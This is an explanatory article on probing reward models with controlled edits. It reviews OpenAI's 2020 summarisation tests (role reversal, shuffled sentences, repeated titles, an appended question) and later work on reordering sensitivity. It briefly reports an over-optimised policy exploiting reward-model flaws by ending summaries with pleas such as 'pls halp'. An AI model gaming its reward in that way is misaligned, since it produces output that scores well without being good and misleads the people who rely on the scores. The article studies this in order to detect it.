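# Unit tests for reward models: what reordered and repeated text reveals about their scores

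## What is a reward model, and what is a unit test for one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and rates how good the response is, usually with a single number. Developers train it on human preferences, then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among that model's outputs. They need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two candidates. A unit test for a reward model is a small, controlled edit to a text, chosen so that the tester knows the correct result before running the model.

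Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the procedure in a form still recognisable today in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They took posts from Reddit, gathered several summaries of each, and paid people to pick the better of two. Each pick yields a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with one marked as better. The team released 64,832 such comparisons. The labels are noisy. On a subset of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent, so a reward model that matched every label would partly be matching noise.

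The network is a language model with an added linear layer that outputs one number, the score. Stiennon and colleagues added this layer to a model already fine-tuned to write summaries. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual implementation, in which the layer computes the score from the model's internal representation at the last token of the text.

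### From preference pairs to scores

Training needs a link between scores and choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge picks A over B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

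P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.9, the margin is 0.3, and the model's predicted probability that a person would choose A is σ(0.3), or about 57 per cent. With a margin of 3, it would be about 95 per cent.

The loss for one preference pair is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), and training minimises its average over the dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.55 if the labeller chose A and 0.85 if the labeller chose B. With a margin of 3, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. Each training step widens the margin in favour of the response the labeller chose, but this effect weakens as the margin grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

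This loss does not fix a zero point for the scores. Adding 100 to both scores gives 101.2 and 100.9, and the margin is still 0.3. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, a model could also add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 5 from the score of every response to another without changing the loss. A score of 0.9 therefore means nothing on its own, and the loss gives no reason to compare scores across prompts. Developers choose a zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted them so that the starting policy's outputs averaged 0. That policy was a language model fine-tuned on human demonstrations but not yet optimised against any reward model. A test therefore has to compare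 scores for responses to the same prompt, and a tolerance such as "within 0.1" can be strict for one reward model and lax for another.

### Scalar, generative and process reward models

The network described so far is a scalar reward model, meaning it outputs one number. Surveys such as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classify it as "discriminative", and *RRC* (2026) lists discriminative and generative models as the two mainstream designs.

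A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. Lambert's textbook reprints an early prompt of this kind from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs a language model to compare two answers, explain its judgement briefly and finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. It also tells the model to disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, presumably because the designers expected these to cause errors. Some generative models skip the explanation, and the developer takes the probability of a verdict token as the score. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls these models probability-based and those that write an explanation critique-based. Whether generative models judge better is unsettled. According to the survey, they generalise more robustly to unfamiliar data, but according to the textbook,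 they tend to trail existing reward models on the standard evaluations.

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the score of step t as σ(f(x, s₁…s_t)), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x and all the steps so far. The user combines the step scores, for instance by taking their mean or minimum. A tester who inserts an error into the chain can check whether the score fell and at which step.

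### Why an error costs more here

The language model whose outputs the reward model trains or selects is the policy. The simpler use of the score is best-of-n sampling: the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning the developer changes the policy itself, adjusting its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

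R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The second term subtracts reward for responses that have become much more likely than they were at the start. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained.

Responses that a reward model overrates become more common among the outputs when its score is used, because both uses push outputs towards whatever scores well. By contrast, a classifier that misjudges one leaf photograph in a hundred will keep roughly that error rate as long as the kind of photographs stays the same. Suppose that one response in a hundred contains a flaw that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. The flaw seldom appears in randomly drawn pairs, so it barely lowers accuracy on them. Best-of-100 sampling picks a flawed response whenever there is one, which happens for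 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, of prompts if the samples are independent. Reinforcement learning can raise that share further, since it makes the model being trained produce the flaw more often.

Many such flaws involve a spurious feature, which is a property of the text that affects the score but has no bearing on quality. Length and formatting are the usual examples. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea by dividing an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, and spurious ones. It assumes that the true reward is independent of the spurious attributes once the question and the causal attributes are fixed. Training data do not mark which attributes are causal. If labellers mostly chose longer answers because those answers contained more, then length also predicts the label, and the Bradley-Terry loss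 has no term to separate length from content.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect score. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Over-optimisation is the stage after this peak, when a policy's reward keeps rising while its quality, as judged by people, falls.

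Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, September 2026) ran a larger variant with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examined how the amount of preference data affects the achievable gain. The gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, and this law fitted their results closely (R² of 97 to 99 per cent). Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no more information to use. By this law, doubling the ceiling on the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Both experiments measure quality with another reward model, so they show the shape of the curve more reliably than the point at which human readers would notice the decline.

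### The parts of a probe

If more data removes errors this slowly, it makes sense to look for particular errors directly, before optimisation magnifies them. A probe, informally called a "unit test", is a set of test cases made by one kind of controlled edit. Each case has a base text, an edit, an expected verdict fixed beforehand and a pass criterion. An invariance probe uses an edit that should leave the score or the ranking unchanged, and a directional probe uses one that should move the score in a stated direction. Two invented cases, both for the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?", show the difference.

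| Part | Invariance probe | Directional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Base text | "Boil it for nine minutes, then cool it under the tap." | The same |
| Edit | "nine minutes" becomes "9 minutes" | "nine minutes" becomes "ninety minutes" |
| Expected verdict | The score stays where it was | The score falls |
| Pass criterion | The score moves by less than a tolerance set in advance | The edited text scores lower than the base text |

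A tester repeats the edit on hundreds of answers and reports the pass rate, the share of cases where the reward model produces the expected result.

Invariance probes measure robustness, which is whether a score stays the same when the text changes in ways that shouldn't matter, while directional probes measure sensitivity to changes that should. Neither result means much alone. For example, a network that returned 0 for every text would pass every invariance probe.

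Few edits leave a response's quality exactly unchanged, which complicates invariance tests. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) give the example of putting quotation marks around a response, which preserves its meaning, though a reader could fairly mark down the style. They therefore apply the same edit to both responses in a preference pair and require only that the better one still score higher. This means a reward model can pass even if it lowers both scores heavily for a trivial change.

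The expected verdict also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that formatting may be irrelevant to a judge of faithfulness but relevant to a judge of professionalism, and that added detail should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage. One of their test cases for a toxicity judge takes a neutral sentence about a neighbourhood energy programme and appends a belittling remark that contains no profanity. The case passes if the new toxicity score is at least the old score minus ε, a small allowance for random variation between runs. A judge that missed the insult would return the same score twice and still pass, because the test catches only a score that falls by more than ε. The egg example is stricter because it requires the score to fall, so a model that gave both versions the same score would fail.

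### From software tests to CheckList

In software, a unit test runs one small piece of a program on an input whose correct output the programmer knows. This is difficult to do with a reward model because nobody knows the correct score for an answer about eggs. Other programs have the same problem when their correct output is hard to establish, and in 1998 Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing as a way around it. The tester states how two outputs should relate without specifying what either should be. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates this with a program that squares numbers. The program must give the same result for x and −x, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct square of either.

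*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied unit testing and metamorphic testing to language processing in a method called CheckList. Its minimum functionality tests, which are short examples with known labels, come from unit testing, while its invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing. Most probes of reward models resemble the latter, so "unit test" is a slightly loose name for them. In the same year, OpenAI's summarisation team tested its reward model on edited summaries.

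CheckList first tested sentiment classifiers from 2019. Swapping one place name for another changed the prediction of Google's commercial service in 20.8 per cent of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." to a tweet made the service's sentiment score clearly more positive in 34.6 per cent. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an early open language model, was right on 91.5 per cent of the benchmark's validation sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8 per cent of template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". These failure rates are out of date, but the gap between the two BERT figures is the reason to run probes on reward models as well as measuring held-out accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs kept out of training on which the model's ranking matches the label.

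With CheckList, people had to think of the tests. Ludwick and Hsiao have since used a language-model agent for that step. The agent reads a judge's specification and derives edits and the verdicts expected for them. Across five scoring criteria, it produced 108 distinct kinds of test that suited the judge being tested, compared with seven from a fixed library, though language models also did the checking.

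### Where the analogy breaks

A sorting function that puts 3, 1, 2 in order will do the same for 30, 10, 20, and a programmer can see why by reading the code. A reward model, however, may mark down the ninety-minute egg but miss the same kind of error about rice. Passing one case doesn't guarantee passing the next, so the result of a probe is a rate. Even a perfect rate doesn't rule out failures, because a model that fails 3 per cent of a certain kind of case will still pass 100 random ones in a row about one time in twenty. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that passing some simple fairness checks showed only that the commercial classifiers were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

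A failure is also harder to diagnose than in software. A failing unit test leads to a location in the code, whereas a reward model's failure may come from billions of parameters trained on data the tester never saw, as Terragni says of language models generally. Sometimes the test is at fault. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and found an average failure rate of 18 per cent. When they checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62 per cent were real; in the rest, the edit had changed the meaning or both outputs were acceptable. If that share held for all the failures, the true failure rate would be nearer 11 per cent.

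The largest difference comes after the test, when a policy trains against the reward model. The policy drifts towards the responses that score highest rather than sampling from the tester's cases. Even if the reward model passes 99 per cent of those cases, the 1 per cent it fails may be among those high-scoring responses.

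## What did OpenAI's 2020 tests of summary reward models find?

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested two of their own summarisation reward models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on pairs of summaries in which one was clearly better. Both models nearly always gave a lower score to a summary that swapped the roles of the people in a story. They did worse on shuffled sentences, and the larger model scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about four cases out of ten.

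### How the team built the pairs

Long Reddit posts often include a short summary by the poster, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The team's dataset has 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships. Each has a summary by its poster of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), which served as the reference. The team trained both reward models on the same human comparisons, which covered only these references and summaries written by language models. The training data therefore didn't include bare titles or shuffled extracts as summaries.

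For each test, the team paired a summary A with a summary B that should be worse, and the reward model passed if it scored A higher. The size of the difference didn't matter, and a model that guessed would pass half the time.

| Summary A (should win) | Summary B | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with the people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
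| Three random sentences, in the post's order | The same, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Post title | The title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary (posts from r/tifu only) | The same plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Post title | A random post's title | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Post title | A random title from the same subreddit | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Reference summary | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
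| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

In the top five rows, B is an edited copy of A, so these rows are directional probes. The other rows compare two different texts, and it is less certain that A should score higher when B is an extract from the post. On news articles, the team's labellers preferred the first three sentences, which they rated 6.23 out of 7, to the reference summary, which they rated 5.54. Simple extracts from Reddit posts did poorly with people, so the team's choice of A as the better text is reasonable for those posts on average, though not necessarily for every pair.

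### Reversed roles and shuffled sentences

Reversing the roles keeps the length and nearly all the words. In an invented example, "my roommate charged her friend rent" becomes "her friend charged my roommate rent". A model that only counted words or rewarded length could not distinguish the two sentences. The 1.3B model failed 6.9 per cent of the cases and the 6.7B model failed 2.6 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the scores depend on who did what. It is weaker evidence that the models compared the summary with the post, because some reversals are implausible regardless of the post. For example, "the postman bit the dog" is less likely than "the dog bit the postman". A tester could measure this effect by scoring both versions against an unrelated post, but the appendix reports no such check.

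The tests with wrong titles come closer to showing whether the models use the post. Another post's title makes sense on its own, and only the post shows that it is wrong. Both models picked the right title at least 97 per cent of the time, even when the wrong one came from the same subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject) and the general topic was less helpful. They must have used the post at least to match its subject matter.

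The reward models made more errors when sentences were shuffled. The larger model scored the shuffled version higher in about a quarter of cases, and the smaller one did so in 32 per cent of cases with opening sentences and 39 per cent with random ones. Both were still more sensitive to shuffling than ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Stiennon and colleagues point out that ROUGE is largely insensitive to this edit. Shuffling whole sentences keeps every word and breaks phrases only where two sentences meet.

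It is hard to know how much higher the pass rate should be, since some sentences read just as well in another order. A random shuffle of three sentences also has a one in six chance of leaving them in their original order, unless the tester rules that out. The appendix has no information on whether the team did. If it didn't, up to a sixth of the pairs contained two identical texts, and whether a reward model passed on those pairs depended only on how the team counted ties.

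### A repeated title

The larger model did better on role reversal and on both shuffling tests, but much worse on repetition. The smaller model preferred the doubled title in 15.4 per cent of cases and the larger model did so in 41.6 per cent, not far from the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy figures would choose the larger reward model, with no reason to suspect that it handled repeated text worse. On pairs of summaries written by OpenAI's 1.3B supervised model (a language model trained only to imitate the references), the small reward model agreed with labellers 65.8 per cent of the time and the large one 70.8 per cent. Across seven reward models of different sizes, each doubling in size added about 1.8 points of validation accuracy. That trend predicts a gain of about 4 points between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, close to the 5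 points in this comparison.

The larger model also scored lower than the smaller one on two other tests. It preferred the reference to the post's first three sentences in 56.4 per cent of cases, down from 63.0, and to three random sentences in 59.5 per cent, down from 69.5. Length may connect these results, because a doubled title is always longer than a single one and three sentences from a post are often longer than a reference. But adding "What should I do?" also makes a summary longer, and the larger model improved by 40 points on that test, so length can't be the whole explanation.

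### A question in the wrong place

The appended question is the most carefully targeted test in the set. Many posts in the dataset ask for advice, and the team told labellers that a good summary should serve the same purpose as the post. One rubric uses asking for advice as its example. A closing question can therefore improve the summary of most posts, and a reward model that learned to favour closing questions would often agree with the labels.

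The team looked for posts where this habit would give the wrong answer and used r/tifu, a subreddit where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. It supplies 6.6 per cent of the training posts. The team added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries of r/tifu posts, which misrepresents what the posters wanted. The 1.3B model preferred the version with the question in 65.7 per cent of cases, so the edit usually raised the score. This is the only row in the table where a model did worse than guessing. The question is a spurious feature in these summaries, though it would not be in a summary of an advice post.

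The same method would work for other shortcuts. A tester finds a property that usually accompanies quality in the training data, finds a group of prompts where it doesn't, and adds the property to responses to those prompts. With r/tifu, the reward models probably had the information they needed, since the team's input format for Reddit posts begins with the subreddit's name.

The larger model passed 74.5 per cent of the time, which could mean that it had learned when a question is appropriate, or that it scores any finished summary lower when a stock sentence is added to the end. The table doesn't include the same edit on advice posts whose references contain no question, which would help to decide between these explanations. If the larger model's score rose on those posts and fell on r/tifu, it would be responding to the post.

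A policy can exploit the kind of error the smaller model made. The team over-optimised one policy against an earlier 1.3B reward model, and most of the resulting summaries shown in the paper end with a plea such as "pls halp". Many of the posts did ask for help, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Edits made by people

Besides the edits described so far, which follow fixed rules, the team asked labellers to improve reference summaries and summaries from the supervised models by hand. A different labeller then compared the original with the edited version without knowing which was which. These comparisons give a human pass rate to compare with those of the reward models.

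| Effect of the edit on length | People preferred the edit | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

Across all the edits, the larger model's rate of preferring the improved summary was within 2 points of people's. The model did about as well as people when the edit made the summary longer, but fell 10 points behind them when the edit made it shorter. This weakness has little effect on the total because, judging from the averages, only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary.

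People also preferred lengthening edits more often than shortening ones, by 12 points. Adding a missing fact may be a more obvious improvement than cutting a phrase, or the labellers may have somewhat preferred longer summaries. For both reward models, the difference was 23 points. The larger model's pass rate was 2.4 points higher than the smaller one's on each kind of edit, so its preference for length was no weaker.

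The larger reward model rejected about as many lengthening edits as people did, but apparently not the same ones. Stiennon and colleagues report that on these edits it chose the same summary as the human judge 80.2 per cent of the time. Two judges who decided independently, choosing the edit 89.2 and 88.6 per cent of the time, would agree on 0.892 × 0.886 + 0.108 × 0.114, or 80.3 per cent. On shortening edits, the model and the judge agreed 65.5 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent expected from independent choices, so their judgements did overlap somewhat. The comparison is rough because the agreement figures leave out cases where the labeller was uncertain.

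The appendix lists seven small edits and how much each changed the score. In one, the original summary says of a crush, "She doesn't like me and I don't like her", and the editor changed the last part to "I still like her". The score rose by 0.64, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a 65 per cent chance that a labeller would prefer the corrected version. This prediction was in the right direction, but its confidence was modest for an edit that reverses the meaning of a clause.

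Six of the seven edits raised the score. The other, to a summary about a smashed phone, lowered it by 0.64. The team drew these examples at random from small edits that changed the score by more than 0.5 in either direction, so they illustrate what the model could detect and leave out small edits that barely changed the score.

### Missing sample sizes and two sets of figures

The ten constructed tests have no human baseline, unlike the hand-made edits, so 100 per cent may not be the right target for them. When an editor set out to improve a summary, a second person preferred the result only 85.6 per cent of the time. If people noticed shuffled sentences at a similar rate, the larger model's 75.5 per cent would be a moderate shortfall. Most readers would presumably reject a title printed twice, so 58.4 per cent on that test would be a serious failure.

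The table of constructed tests also lacks sample sizes and error bars. If each row used only 100 pairs and the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 6 points for most of the edits. The 26-point fall on repeated titles and the 40-point rise on the r/tifu question would still be very unlikely to be due to chance. The 7-point gain on shuffled opening sentences could be due to chance, since it would take about 300 pairs for a gain of that size to reach two standard errors. The differences of 1 or 2 points between the title rows are too small to support any conclusion.

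The r/tifu test was probably small. The team set aside about 5 per cent of its posts for validation and used 1,913 of these to choose between models, which left roughly 4,200. If r/tifu's share of those matches its share of the training posts, the test had about 280 posts. Each pass rate would then have a standard error of just under 3 points, small enough to establish that the 1.3B model did worse than guessing.

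The table compares only two networks, so testing them on more pairs would not show whether size caused the differences. For each size, the team trained between 3 and 10 versions with different random seeds, because the order of the training data and the initial weights of the scoring layer affected the results. It kept the version that performed best on part of the validation set. Another 6.7B model from the same batch might have handled repeated titles better. The figures show that a reward model with higher overall accuracy can be worse on a particular edit, but they do not show that larger reward models generally tolerate repetition.

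The paper's main text and appendix also give different pass rates for the same tests. For role reversal, the main text gives 92.9 and 97.2 per cent, while the appendix gives 93.1 and 97.4. For all the hand-made edits, the main text gives 79.4 per cent for the smaller model, 82.8 for the larger and 84.1 for people, compared with 81.2, 83.7 and 85.6 in the appendix. The February 2022 revision still contains both sets of figures, with no explanation. Most of the differences are too small to matter. The largest is for edits that shorten a summary, where the main text gives 62.6 per cent for the larger model and 76.4 for people, a gap of 14 points instead of 10.

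## What do reordered sentences and words test?

Reordering a text changes only the arrangement of its words. A reward model that responded only to vocabulary would give the reordered text the same score, so reordering tests whether the score also depends on structure. OpenAI's team shuffled sentences, but a tester can move smaller or larger units, and how the model should score the result depends on which units are moved.

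| What moves | Example | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Words in a sentence | "The dog chased the ball" becomes "ball the chased dog the" | The score falls |
| Sentences in an argument or story | The conclusion comes before its reasons | The score falls |
| Items in an unordered list | The countries that border Switzerland | The score stays where it was |
| Items in an ordered list | The steps of a recipe | The score falls |
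| Steps in a chain of reasoning | A total comes before the amounts it adds up | The score falls if a step now precedes one it depends on |
| Two candidates in the prompt of a generative reward model | Answers A and B swap places | The same answer wins |

### Words

Scrambling the words of a response makes it nearly unreadable, so its score should fall. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) used this edit to test automatic text metrics. Research on earlier language models gives a reason to try it on reward models too, even though the test looks too easy to be worth running.

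Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, studied classifiers that label whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They made 100 versions of each example by scrambling both sentences so that no word kept its place, then checked whether the classifier still gave the original's correct label. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model fine-tuned for the task, labelled 90.6 per cent of the intact examples correctly. It gave the correct label to at least one scrambled version of 98.7 per cent of the examples.

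The 98.7 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a program guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 100 attempts. It is more useful to look only at the examples that RoBERTa had labelled correctly when they were intact. RoBERTa gave the correct label to 70.7 per cent of their scrambled versions. A classifier that ignored order would score 100 per cent on this measure, and guessing would score about 33. Two human experts labelled 200 scrambled examples and got 58 and 38 per cent right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because the team had selected examples on which it succeeded.

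Shared words explain part of this. If both sentences mention boats, bars and restaurants, "implies" is a reasonable guess in any word order. According to *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024), language models are insensitive to word order when it is redundant, either because it adds little information or because the words alone are enough to recover it.

Ordinary training had also not discouraged models from ignoring word order. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled examples, the share of examples with at least one correctly labelled scramble fell from 98.4 to 32.8 per cent, while accuracy on intact text stayed at about 90 per cent. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) also raised sensitivity to word order by training models to mark scrambled text as invalid.

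Results for newer language models are more mixed. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4 could handle words with scrambled letters almost perfectly. But *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the order of the input changed the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with larger effects for longer inputs. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) asked models to restore scrambled expressions. Even when a model could explain the normal form of an expression well, it recovered the exact order only 18.4 per cent of the time if no neighbouring parts had stayed together, and 40.2 per cent of the time if two neighbouring pairs had.

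These results show that a network can reach high accuracy while making little use of word order if its training examples seldom require it. Preference pairs probably seldom require it either, because both responses usually come from fluent language models and differ more in content than in arrangement. But the results don't show that reward models ignore word order. The classifiers of 2021 had to choose one of three labels and had no way to reject a garbled sentence, whereas a reward model can give it a low score. OpenAI's role-reversal test also tests word order, and the larger reward model passed it 97.4 per cent of the time.

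Role reversal is a better test than a full scramble because the edited sentence stays grammatical. A reward model can pass a scramble test by scoring ungrammatical text lower, without using word order to determine who did what.

The position of the scramble may also matter. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) shuffled ten consecutive tokens at the start, middle or end of a text to test MAUVE, a metric that compares machine-written with human-written text using a language model's internal representation of the last token. With GPT-2 as the language model, the score fell by 4.7 per cent for a shuffle at the start, 1.8 per cent in the middle and 97.9 per cent at the end. With RoBERTa, it fell substantially in all three cases. Scalar reward models usually compute their score at the last token too, so they may share this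 imbalance unless preference training corrects it. Testing for it requires scrambling earlier text as well as final sentences.

### Sentences

Shuffling a text's sentences leaves each one grammatical. A reward model should still score a shuffled argument or story lower, because a conclusion may now come before its reasons, or "he" before the man's name. Overlap metrics such as ROUGE largely fail to detect these problems.

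ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a reference. Shuffling neither adds nor removes words, so ROUGE-1 cannot change. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. A summary of three 12-word sentences has 35 such pairs, 33 inside the sentences and 2 where sentences meet. Moving whole sentences keeps the 33 and breaks at most 2. If the reference were identical to the original summary, ROUGE-2 would fall from 100 per cent to no lower than 33/35, or 94 per cent. Shuffling the 36 words individually would preserve only about one pair on average, and ROUGE-2 would drop to about 3 per cent. An ordinary reference would rarely contain the two pairs where sentences meet, so moving whole sentences would usually not lower the score at all.

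ROUGE-L is more sensitive to order because it uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Against the identical reference, four of the five other sentence orders would lower the score to 24/36, or 67 per cent, and the fifth, a complete reversal, would lower it to 33 per cent. A common variant matches the texts sentence by sentence, so it doesn't detect reordered sentences.

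He et al. switched sentences to test a range of metrics. MAUVE failed with two of its three underlying language models, and one variant of BARTScore, another neural metric, also failed. They do not list ROUGE as failing this test, but they counted any drop in the average score, however small, as a pass.

Sentence shuffling has been a standard test of coherence since 2008. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (Laban, Dai and colleagues, 2021) ran it on language models with no training for the task. A model passed when it gave the intact text a higher probability than the shuffled one. GPT-2-medium, from 2019, passed on 91.2 per cent of newspaper articles and 88.9 per cent of stories from r/tifu, the subreddit that OpenAI used for its misplaced question.

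Most reward models start from a language model, so they may be able to detect shuffled sentences before any preference training. GPT-2 was given only the text, so a reward model can also pass without using the prompt. Passing is therefore little evidence that a reward model checks whether a summary fits its post.

Laban and colleagues made the test harder by shuffling blocks of up to five sentences while keeping the order within each block. On r/tifu stories, GPT-2-medium's accuracy fell from 89.5 per cent with single sentences to 53.8 per cent with five-sentence blocks, close to guessing. On newspaper articles, it fell from 95.3 to 85.3 per cent, while human accuracy stayed between 93 and 97.5 per cent. A similar test would suit long responses from current language models, where paragraph order matters.

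No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated OpenAI's sentence shuffle on a current reward model, so it is unknown whether the error rate has fallen from about a quarter in 2020.

### Faults in shuffle probes

Anyone who repeats the test should exclude shuffles that leave the sentences in their original order. With three sentences, this happens in one random shuffle in six, so a perfect reward model would pass only 83 per cent of cases if ties count as failures, but 100 per cent if they count as passes. If OpenAI's team left the unchanged pairs in, its larger model's 75.5 per cent on opening sentences could correspond to 91 per cent on the changed pairs (with ties as failures) or 71 per cent (with ties as passes).

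A random shuffle of four sentences has a one in 24 chance of leaving them in their original order, and a shuffle of five has a one in 120 chance. The chance is higher for shuffling blocks of sentences, because there are fewer blocks to reorder. A ten-sentence text has only two five-sentence blocks, so half of all random shuffles change nothing.

Excluding the original order solves this, but some of the remaining shuffles change the order only slightly. *CRoS* (2026), which reorders reasoning steps, keeps only shuffles with a low Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of units in their original order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. For three sentences, τ is 1/3 for the orders 1-3-2 and 2-1-3, −1/3 for 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and −1 for 3-2-1. A threshold of 0 would keep the last three. Sinha and colleagues' rule that no unit may keep its place would keep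 only 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and each of those leaves two neighbouring sentences together in the right order.

No such rule removes shuffles that read as well as the original. For example, three separate observations about a hotel can come in any order. If a fifth of the shuffles are equally good, a perfect reward model should do no better than chance on those pairs and pass about 90 per cent overall. The tester therefore needs people to judge the same pairs. The readers in Laban and colleagues' study, who included the researchers themselves, did not reach 100 per cent even on full newspaper articles. Three sentences contain fewer clues, so the human rate for them is probably lower.

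A model can also have a high pass rate because it was trained on shuffled text. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on shuffled articles for about ten minutes, and it then detected 97.8 per cent of shuffles. They argue that it had probably learned to detect signs of shuffling rather than to judge coherence in general, and that the test should only be used on models that haven't been trained on shuffled text.

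### List items

Shuffling a list of the countries that border Switzerland is an invariance probe. The list has no correct order, so the score should stay the same. Shuffling the steps of a recipe is a directional probe, because the score should fall. Both probes are needed because a reward model could pass the recipe probe by lowering its score for any reordered list, or pass the country probe by ignoring order.

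Reordering a list of countries will usually change a scalar score slightly, even when the order doesn't affect whether the list is correct. To judge whether the change matters, the tester can compare it with how much the score falls when one country on the list is wrong. If reordering changes the score more than the error does, a correct list could score lower than an incorrect one because of its order.

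The closest published test reorders a list in the prompt rather than the response. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five scalar reward models questions that listed four possible answers. They moved the correct answer to different positions in the list and recorded how often each model gave it the highest score. Accuracy should not depend on position, but it did for all five models. Four did better when the correct answer came first, and the fifth, an older model built on DeBERTa, did better when it came last.

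The effect varied widely between datasets and models. With the options in a running sentence, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 24.3 points between first and last place on school maths problems, but only 1.8 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. At the time, this model led RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, with 89.4 per cent. A model from the same series with 0.6 billion parameters scored only 69.8 per cent on RewardBench 2, but its gap on the maths problems was just 4.4 points. As with OpenAI's repeated titles, the more accurate reward model did worse on a particular edit.

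Users sometimes list options, as when they ask whether to take the train, the bus or the car. Fein and colleagues argue that a policy trained on such scores could learn to favour an option because of its position. For their order test, they measured the reward models but did not train a policy to check this.

### Reasoning steps

The steps of a solution often have only a partial order. Suppose the problem is to count the eggs in three boxes of 12 and two boxes of 6. The steps are 3 × 12 = 36, 2 × 6 = 12 and 36 + 12 = 48. The multiplications can swap places, but the sum has to come after both. Of the five possible reorderings, one is as good as the original and four are worse, so a perfect judge would pass about 90 per cent of the time.

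The expected result also depends on what the score measures. A process reward model should give the sum a low score if it comes first, because no earlier step supports its numbers. If a reward model predicts only whether the final answer is correct, the same shuffle tests for invariance: the score should stay the same, because 48 is correct in any order.

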